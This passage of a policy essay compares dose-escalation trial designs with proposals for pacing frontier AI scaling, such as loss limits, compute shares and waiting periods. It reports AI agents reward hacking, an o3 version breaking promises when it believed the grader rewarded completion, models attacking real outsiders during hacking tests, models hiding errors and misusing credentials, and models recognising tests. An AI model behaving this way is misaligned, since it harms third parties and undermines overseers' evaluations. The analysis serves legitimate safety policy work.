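An alternative to fixed shares would be to let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own aims. It would also slow progress most if AI research were speeding up rapidly, which is when extra time would be most valuable. In the group's own modelling, fixed compute shares would allow slower progress than the nine-month rule at low capability levels and faster progress at high ones. That is a disadvantage of fixed shares if the later steps are the dangerous ones. The modified Fibonacci scheme, by contrast, takes its smallest percentage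 steps last.

The group considers the last option, a maximum level of assessed risk, the best if a government can carry it out well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company with better safeguards could therefore move faster. This limit is the nearest counterpart to EWOC's cap, but EWOC calculates its probability from the patients treated so far, while these assessors would depend heavily on judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares leave less room for either, because every company faces the same percentages.

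### Prediction loss as a measure of the step

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another unit in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should compare models by how well they predict. The post included OpenAI's own measurements, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

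The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

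log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A log-perplexity of L therefore means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is e^(−L). The table shows these probabilities alongside the figures that KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) takes from the post.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
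|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise says that nobody predicted which earlier abilities would appear at which level of loss.

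The window may be close. The research organisation METR analysed OpenAI's 13 published models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

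Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements. No developer would go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a named milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The next limit would then apply. Pachocki considers this urgent because of OpenAI's experience with mathematics. Soon after the company switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

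This is a gate, and the gap between successive limits also sets a step size. But equal gaps in loss need not be equal steps in capability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, and as Pachocki concedes, nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 17 percent if it were 0.30. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow larger and larger steps in capability as models approached the floor.

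### Tokenizers and test data

Log-perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 18 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other's splits it into 24, their averages per token are 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference of 0.15 is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics.

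For this reason and others, O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that limits should depend on tests of what models do in isolated environments. The tokenizer problem itself is easily solved by dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes in the passage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers when comparing models from different developers, so the objection applies to OpenAI's scale and not to loss in general.

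OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for this. The new tokenizer had a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens and so a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the change would therefore tend to make progress look smaller. The switch also came well before 2026, so it can't explain the recent acceleration.

The choice of test text is harder to settle. OpenAI measures loss on a small sample of its own internal code, which other companies can't use. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, because recent models train on more code than older ones. Ivanov calculated losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended, and found that the choice of text made little difference. But Ivanov tested open-weight models, whose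 developers publish the trained model, and OpenAI's models may differ.

Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that are comparable only within one developer's series of models, since these would be enough to show whether a company was speeding up. A common limit requires figures that are comparable across developers, because otherwise a value of 0.70 would be a different barrier for each company.

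Developers might also artificially raise a model's loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that can never write the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones.

### Progress that the loss does not measure

Log-perplexity describes a model before post-training, the stage in which it learns through reinforcement learning to reason, write code and behave as an assistant. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A log-perplexity limit just below that level would have permitted nearly everything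 OpenAI achieved in between.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal reports the main evidence, which compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

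Three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern, with scores rising from 130 to 140 at nearly identical losses. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss gives only a lower bound.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

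The slowdown could well be smaller, because these developers were free to improve both stages. Under a cap, they would move money and staff to post-training, and progress there would probably speed up. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that this shift would favour a kind of training with alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods for when the limit rose.

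Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check these measures. The original proposal already allowed for "other measurements", which narrows the disagreement with Pachocki. Loss is still useful because a developer can know it before post-training begins, and Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast a model's strength. It could serve as an early check, with the decision to continue based on later tests.

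### Limits relative to people

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Progress past each capability threshold would also require evidence of sufficient safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

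Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because every dose-escalation trial has a limit that rises as evidence comes in. But a trial fixes in advance what counts as good evidence, and an independent committee often reviews that evidence. The criticism would have merit if each AI company decided for itself when its safeguards were sufficient.

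OpenAI also used a gate in August, when it held its largest planned training run to wait for evidence from smaller runs. This is much like finishing one cohort before treating the next, although OpenAI set the condition for a single run, not as a standing rule.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic's chief executive has put more emphasis on time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for evaluators embedded in each company, common limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. His reasons included an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached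 critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, though he did not ask for training to stop.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up published on November 30, outlined a possible law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also adopted a small version of such a limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Landymore reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

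Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposed, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six such waits total 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. Six waits of that length would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wanted in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

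The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is the same kind of limit as Anthropic's, but about 20 times as long. Either wait resembles the observation period in a drug trial only if the company uses it to look for problems and a bad finding can extend it.

### Where each rule fits

The table sorts these rules by the clinical design they most resemble and by what they control.

| Rule or proposal | Type | What it controls |
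|---|---|---|
| Early company policies: tests at 2, 4 or 6 times the effective compute | Rule-based | Timing of tests; a bad result closes a gate |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy: risk reports | Closest to risk-capped, by written argument | Gate |
| Nardo: 0.2 orders of magnitude a year | Rule-based | Speed, in raw compute |
| AI Futures Project: pause | Rule-based | Speed, set near zero |
| AI Futures Project: compute shares | Rule-based | Speed, indirectly |
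| AI Futures Project: nine-month-old models | Rule-based | Speed |
| AI Futures Project: maximum assessed risk | Risk-capped | Gate |
| Pachocki: common limits on loss | Rule-based | Gate; the spacing of limits sets a step size |
| Kaplan: capability, evasion and acceleration | Rule-based | Gate |
| OpenAI: limits relative to people | Rule-based | Gate |
| Amodei: 14-day wait | Rule-based | Speed |

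The continual reassessment method is model-based in that it chooses a dose from a fitted curve of harm against dose. None of these approaches to AI scaling is model-based in that sense. OpenAI's published curve plots loss against time and Ivanov's model predicts capability, but neither estimates the probability of harm at the next level.

None of them directly sets how much larger the next model may be. Under a speed limit, a company could save up its allowance and use it in one large step. Under a gate, a company that met the condition could scale up to the next limit, however far away it was.

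## Which assumptions of dose finding fail for AI

Clinical trials have tested ways to choose the next dose, and AI policy has no equivalent for choosing the next scaling step. But the clinical designs rely on assumptions about drugs that all fail for AI to some extent. Investigators assume that a higher dose does at least as much harm as a lower one, that doctors will see the harm within the observation period, that each patient is a separate case, that a toxic dose hurts only the person who takes it, and that one number describes the dose. Investigators who fit a curve also assume that risk changes smoothly enough to estimate at untried doses.

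### Does harm rise with scale?

Investigators can safely assume that 50 mg of a drug is at least as toxic as 33 mg, but a stronger AI model may behave better than a weaker one. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a cheating rate of 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differ within a generation, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs.

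The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from several developers and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, but more capable models did not try more often (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). AISI thinks the details of training probably matter a great deal, as well as capability.

Evidence on the other side comes from a single training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The team trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one test, some copies learned from these documents that the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. The team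 then made each copy promise not to use a certain tool and gave it a task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style, the later versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the evidence was mixed for two of the four main tests. With more training, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it thought would earn a reward. The late version even broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Harm can therefore rise or fall with training, depending on what the model has learned about its graders.

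A comparison across finished models also gave mixed results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for AISI on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders unconnected to the task.

| OpenAI model | Tried to deliver | Anthropic model | Tried to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
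| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each new OpenAI model. Anthropic's rate also rose at first, then fell almost to zero in the models released after Mythos 5. Part of the early rise may reflect greater ability. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, the reasons in their written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as failing to get an account, and a more skilled model with the same inclinations would get past more of them. Greater capability may therefore increase harm while better training reduces it, and nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

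Trials of two drugs offer a partial answer for doses whose order of risk is unknown. Suppose a trial has three doses of one drug and two of another, which makes six combinations. Raising either drug alone shouldn't lower the risk, which leaves only five of the 720 possible rankings. But nobody knows whether a high dose of the first drug with a low dose of the second is riskier than the reverse. Designs like the one that Chen and Mozgunov studied list several plausible rankings, fit a curve under each, and favour the ranking that best fits the results so far. The next cohort gets the combination whose estimated risk under that ranking is closest to the target.

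AI developers have no rule that eliminates so many rankings. They could still list a few, such as one that assumes the new safety training works and one that assumes it doesn't, but results from older models would provide little evidence about which one is right.

Fixed rules and fitted curves both go wrong when the order of the levels by risk is unknown. A rule-based design goes back a level after a bad result, so a team alarmed by Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 18.6 percent cheating rate might return to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats more than three times as often. The continual reassessment method (CRM) can only fit curves that rise. Even isotonic regression, which BOIN uses to choose its final dose, would treat the fall from 62.8 to 8.0 percent as noise and give both Gemini models the average, 35.4 percent.

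### Harm that a test may miss

Anthropic's newer models had a lower attack rate, but they were also much better at recognising the test, so the result may not show how they behave in ordinary use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, and identified this as the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards. Such a test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models did both more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better alignment or greater awareness explained their lower attack rate. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

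A simple model shows why the falling rate is ambiguous. Suppose a model attacks at rate h when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it recognises a share s of the runs as tests, the measured rate is

(1 − s) × h

A fall from 60 to 1 percent could mean that h had fallen to 1 percent, or that h was still 60 percent and the model now recognised 98 percent of the runs as tests. The two models would get the same score, but the second would be just as dangerous as before whenever it didn't suspect a test.

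A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. By the rule of three, 100 runs without an attack put the upper limit on the attack rate at 3 percent. If the model recognised 90 of those runs as tests, only the other ten show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the limit for that behaviour rises to 26 percent.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined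 to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Models are recognizing tests more often. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. In 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked test awareness to a choice the model made, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

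A test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought no real person was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. In the incident that led to their study, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer while describing the person as simulated.

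Dose-finding trials can miss side effects that appear late, but doctors can deal with this by watching patients for longer. Testing an AI model for longer doesn't help if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Developers can also monitor real use, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use among OpenAI's checks. But monitoring may become harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening.

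Missed harm causes errors in every design, but fitting a curve spreads the error to the estimates at other doses. Suppose the investigators had missed the one dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at 33 mg of the invented drug. The 3+3 rule and BOIN would both have moved to 50 mg instead of staying at 33 mg. The CRM's estimates of DLT risk would have been lower at every dose, at 10 percent instead of 28 percent for 50 mg and 29 percent instead of 57 percent for 93 mg. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) would have allowed the step to 50 mg, which it blocks when the DLT is counted.

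### Many runs of one model

Three patients at the same dose have different bodies, so three good results are separate pieces of evidence. But a thousand runs of an AI model all use the same trained network, so a flaw in one run may show up in many others.

Repeated runs of one scenario therefore provide less information than the same number of runs on new scenarios. If a tester runs 25 scenarios five times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, each set of five is equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7, independent runs. The 125 runs are then equivalent to about 42 independent ones. If none of them shows cheating, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 percent on the rate of cheating, instead of 2.4 percent.

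A developer also trains very few models at each scale, often only one. If the event of interest is that a training run produces a dangerous model, each run is a cohort of one patient. At 95 percent confidence, one good result rules out only a danger rate above 95 percent, and five in a row lower that limit to 45 percent. The five runs are not true repeats either, because developers change the data and training methods each time, whereas a dose-finding trial gives every cohort the same drug.

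AI testers can replay the same case with one thing changed, whereas doctors cannot return a patient to the hour before a DLT. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5 back to the moment before its attack and edited its notes to suggest that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, it attacked in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. For harms that testers can provoke safely, replaying cases lets them learn far more about a single model than doctors learn about a dose from a phase I trial.

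Fixed rules are less reliable when results are not independent, because their thresholds assume that each result is new evidence. The problem is worse for fitted curves, because a curve based on thousands of correlated runs will look very precise, and it also uses results from earlier models that were trained differently. If a new training method changes the relationship between scale and harm, those older results may make the estimate worse.

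### Harm that reaches other people

When a trial patient is given too high a dose of a drug, the harm is mostly confined to that patient, who agreed to take part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), however, says that in AISI's July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations outside the tests. AISI reported no lasting damage, but a successful attack on widely used software could have spread to many more victims.

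A target rate of 30 percent makes sense only if each event does limited harm. Ruling out even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per training run would take about 300 runs without a catastrophe. A rule that stops after the first bad event is also of little use if that event is irreversible.

EWOC can account for the size of the harm, because its cap on the chance of an overshoot depends on how much worse an overshoot is than an undershoot. If an overshoot were 999 times as bad, the cap would be 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1 percent. After nine patients, even 10 mg of the invented drug had a 1 percent chance of exceeding the target, so the trial would have to stop. A developer could meet such a strict cap only by assuming most of the answer beforehand. So neither fixed rules nor fitted curves work when harm is unbounded, because fixed rules respond only after events occur, and a fitted curve's estimates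 of very small risks come mostly from the prior.

Many AI harms are bounded, though. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. Developers could count minor events like this and treat them as a warning, as accelerated titration does with moderate side effects. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on small tasks suggests worse problems when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but nobody has established how many small events should count as a warning of a large one. With the drug cyclopentenylcytosine, moderate side effects gave very little warning of a DLT.

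### What counts as the dose

Training compute is a much less reliable unit of dose than a milligram of a drug, which is the same from one cohort to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. A rule that called for new safety tests only when training compute rose would not have required any for GPT-5.

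Better algorithms are one of several ways to strengthen a model without a larger training run, because they get more out of the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this gain at about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, effective compute, which includes the gain, would increase fourfold in about 13 months with training compute held fixed. But effective compute reduces different changes to one number. As Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out, better algorithms can provide more copies of a model, faster copies or more intelligent ones. A million copies of a familiar model may pose quite different dangers from one copy of a much smarter model.

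Developers can also shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which changes what the model learns from even if total compute stays the same. The o3 experiment suggests that a long enough reinforcement learning run can change how a model trades off what its grader rewards against what its developer wants.

Inference compute, the computing a model uses each time it works on a problem, adds to the dose after training ends. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses OpenAI's charts for the o1 model, which show scores on a mathematics contest rising with both training and time spent on each answer. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor.

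Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts and the user can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). A tester who allowed only one attempt would measure a much lower dose than a determined user could reach.

The closest clinical comparison to AI scaling is a trial of several drugs at once. With four levels each of pretraining, algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference, there are 256 combinations, and a developer will test only a handful. A fixed rule that limits only one of the four leaves developers free to raise the others. A curve fitted with compute as its only input would put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. A model-based design could in principle include all four inputs, but there are too few large training runs to estimate that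 many unknowns. Measuring the finished model's capability avoids some of these problems, though more inference can still raise that capability later.

### How well scale predicts capability

Even with a suitable measure of the dose, developers would need to estimate what happens at the next level. Whitfill and colleagues compared training compute with the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people. They used two families of models, each with roughly constant algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91 percent of the variation not due to the choice of family or benchmark, and 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. On this line, quadrupling compute nearly doubles the task length (4^0.454 = 1.9).

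These percentages measure how well the line fits existing models, which is easier than predicting a new one. The data also level off at the top, where a developer would have to extrapolate, although the adjustment makes them level off less.

Predictions for particular tasks are much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the experimental setup could completely change the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* gives one reason prediction is difficult, that some abilities appear only after compute passes a threshold that differs from task to task. Its method uses small models to predict a larger model's loss, then converts that loss into a task score. Loss is easier to predict, but it can also depart from its trend,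 as OpenAI's did in early 2026.

The size of AI progress in 2026 depended heavily on the measure used. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March, the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, it had verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI reported a much smaller jump that month on its Capabilities Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the previous record was 169. That five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate of 14 points a year.

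A model's score on one test can jump suddenly even if the model itself improves gradually. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task 0.5 percent of the time (0.90^50). At 99 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent of the time. An index that averages many tasks smooths out such jumps because they happen at different points. But a dangerous ability may be more like a single long task than an average, so a developer watching the index could miss it when it appears.

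A dose-toxicity curve for AI would also need to predict both capability and the rate of harm. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, so an accurate capability forecast would still leave the rate of harm uncertain.

Poor extrapolation does the most harm in model-based designs, which choose the next dose by extrapolating from a fitted curve. Rule-based designs don't forecast, but they rely on a small step in compute having a small effect, and they also fail when it doesn't. In the earlier example of an abrupt jump at 50 mg, though, they would lower the dose sooner than the CRM.

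## Working out the next AI training step under each rule

To size a training step the way a trial team sizes a dose, a developer must decide five things before training starts: which harm to limit, how to measure the step, how much risk to accept, which rule to use, and which events will make later steps smaller. The two cases below work through these decisions, first for a frequent harm that the developer can undo and then for a catastrophe that has never happened. Their counts, rates and cost ratios are all illustrative.

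### Naming the harm and measuring the step

Testers must be able to count the harm in the same way for every model. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report such problems. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* mentions models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. These should not be combined into a single count, because hiding an error and misusing a credential need different tests and do different damage. Case one therefore counts only unauthorised actions, in which a model uses a file, credential or network connection that its task does not allow. Every model gets the same 1,000 tasks, and a task with one or more such actions counts once.

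The developer also needs to measure the step with something it can set or forecast before training ends. It could do this with pretraining loss, but according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. The same report mentions Anthropic's evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments helped cause some recent incidents. If most unauthorised actions come from reinforcement learning, a limit on pretraining loss would not address their source.

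Calendar time is no better as a measure of step size. At the rates Cotra and Denain found, six months of progress lowered OpenAI's log-perplexity by about 0.011 before February 2026 and by about 0.078 afterwards. The examples here use effective compute and make the generous assumption that it covers both stages of training.

### Case one: a frequent harm that the company can undo

The company has tested three models.

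| Model | Effective compute | Tasks with an unauthorised action, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 16 | 16 |

Suppose the company accepts a rate of 3 percent, because its staff can reverse these actions quickly.

Under a fixed fourfold rule, the next model gets 64 units of compute, regardless of the counts. Anthropic's 2023 policy would add its sixfold margin, which requires forecasting where the danger starts. The rate has doubled with each fourfold increase in compute, so it grows with the square root of compute and would reach 3 percent at about 56 units (16 × (3/1.6)²). The margin would set the limit at a sixth of that, or about 9 units. Model C already exceeds this limit, so the company would have to pause until it had stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold margin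 in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how wide a margin should be.

An interval table uses only the latest count. With BOIN's default settings, a target of 3 percent gives boundaries of 2.35 and 3.57 percent. The company would go up after 23 or fewer unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks, stay after 24 to 35, and go back after 36 or more. Staying would mean training another model of the same size with better safeguards, and going back would mean returning to model B. Model C had 16 unauthorised actions, so the company goes up to the next level on its list, which is 64 units if the levels are fourfold apart. It would do the same if the three counts had been 1, 4 and 16, even though continuing that trend would give 64 unauthorised actions next time.

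A fitted curve does use the trend. Its predicted rate at 64 units is 3.2 percent, just over the limit, so the company would take a 3.5-fold step instead. But the curve is based on only 28 events, and the 95 percent interval for the rate at 64 units runs from 1.3 to 7.7 percent.

An overdose cap takes that uncertainty into account. If the company considers an overshoot three times as bad as an undershoot, it can accept a 25 percent chance of exceeding 3 percent. That chance is about 56 percent at 64 units and falls to 25 percent at about 35 units, a 2.2-fold step.

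| Rule | Next step | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fourfold rule, no margin | 4-fold | 3.2% |
| Interval table, levels fourfold apart | 4-fold | 3.2% |
| Fitted curve | 3.5-fold | 3.0% |
| Overdose cap, 25 percent | 2.2-fold | 2.4% |
| Overdose cap, 10 percent | 1.6-fold | 2.0% |

For a harm like this, even the largest step is defensible, because it would probably take the rate only slightly past the limit and the company could withdraw the model.

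These figures treat the 1,000 tasks as independent. If they were 200 scenarios run five times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, they would give about as much information as 333 independent tasks. The curve would stay the same, but the 25 percent cap would allow a 1.7-fold step instead of a 2.2-fold one.

A good result can distort the fitted curve more than a bad one. Suppose better safety training had reduced model C's count from 16 to 2. The counts would then be 4, 8 and 2, and a curve that cannot fall as compute rises would fit best as a flat line at about 0.5 percent. That line would never reach 3 percent, so the curve would not limit the size of the next step. A company that uses a curve therefore needs a separate maximum step size, much as the continual reassessment method needs a ban on skipping doses.

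Unlike dose finders, AI developers can also change the thing they are testing. If a fix halved the rate at every scale, model C's rate would be 0.8 percent and the fitted curve would allow a 14-fold step instead of a 3.5-fold one. The prospect of a larger step gives the company a strong reason to invest in the fix, but also to assume that a fix that works on model C will work on a model 14 times as large.

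### Case two: a catastrophe that has never happened

Now suppose the harm is a catastrophe that no model has caused. The company has trained three frontier models safely, accepts at most a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per training step, and considers an overshoot 999 times as bad as an undershoot.

A fixed fourfold rule would still give a fourfold step. An interval table would too, because zero events is below any boundary. A curve fitted to the counts alone would estimate zero risk at every scale.

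Only the overdose cap depends on how bad a mistake would be. With that cost ratio, α is 0.001, so the company can go ahead only if there is at most a 0.1 percent chance that the step's risk exceeds 1 percent. The table gives that chance for three assessors with different opinions, all of whom assume the risk is the same at every step.

| Opinion before the first model | Chance that the risk exceeds 1%, before | After three safe steps | Decision |
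|---|---|---|---|
| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 99% | 96% | Stop |
| The risk averages 1 in 100 | 37% | 36% | Stop |
| The risk averages 1 in 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% | Go ahead |

Three safe steps have almost no effect on the assessors' decisions. The third assessor would have approved the first model, and the other two would still refuse the fourth model. The first assessor would need 687 safe steps in a row before agreeing, and the second would need 589. In practice the prior decides the answer, so the useful debate is about where the prior comes from.

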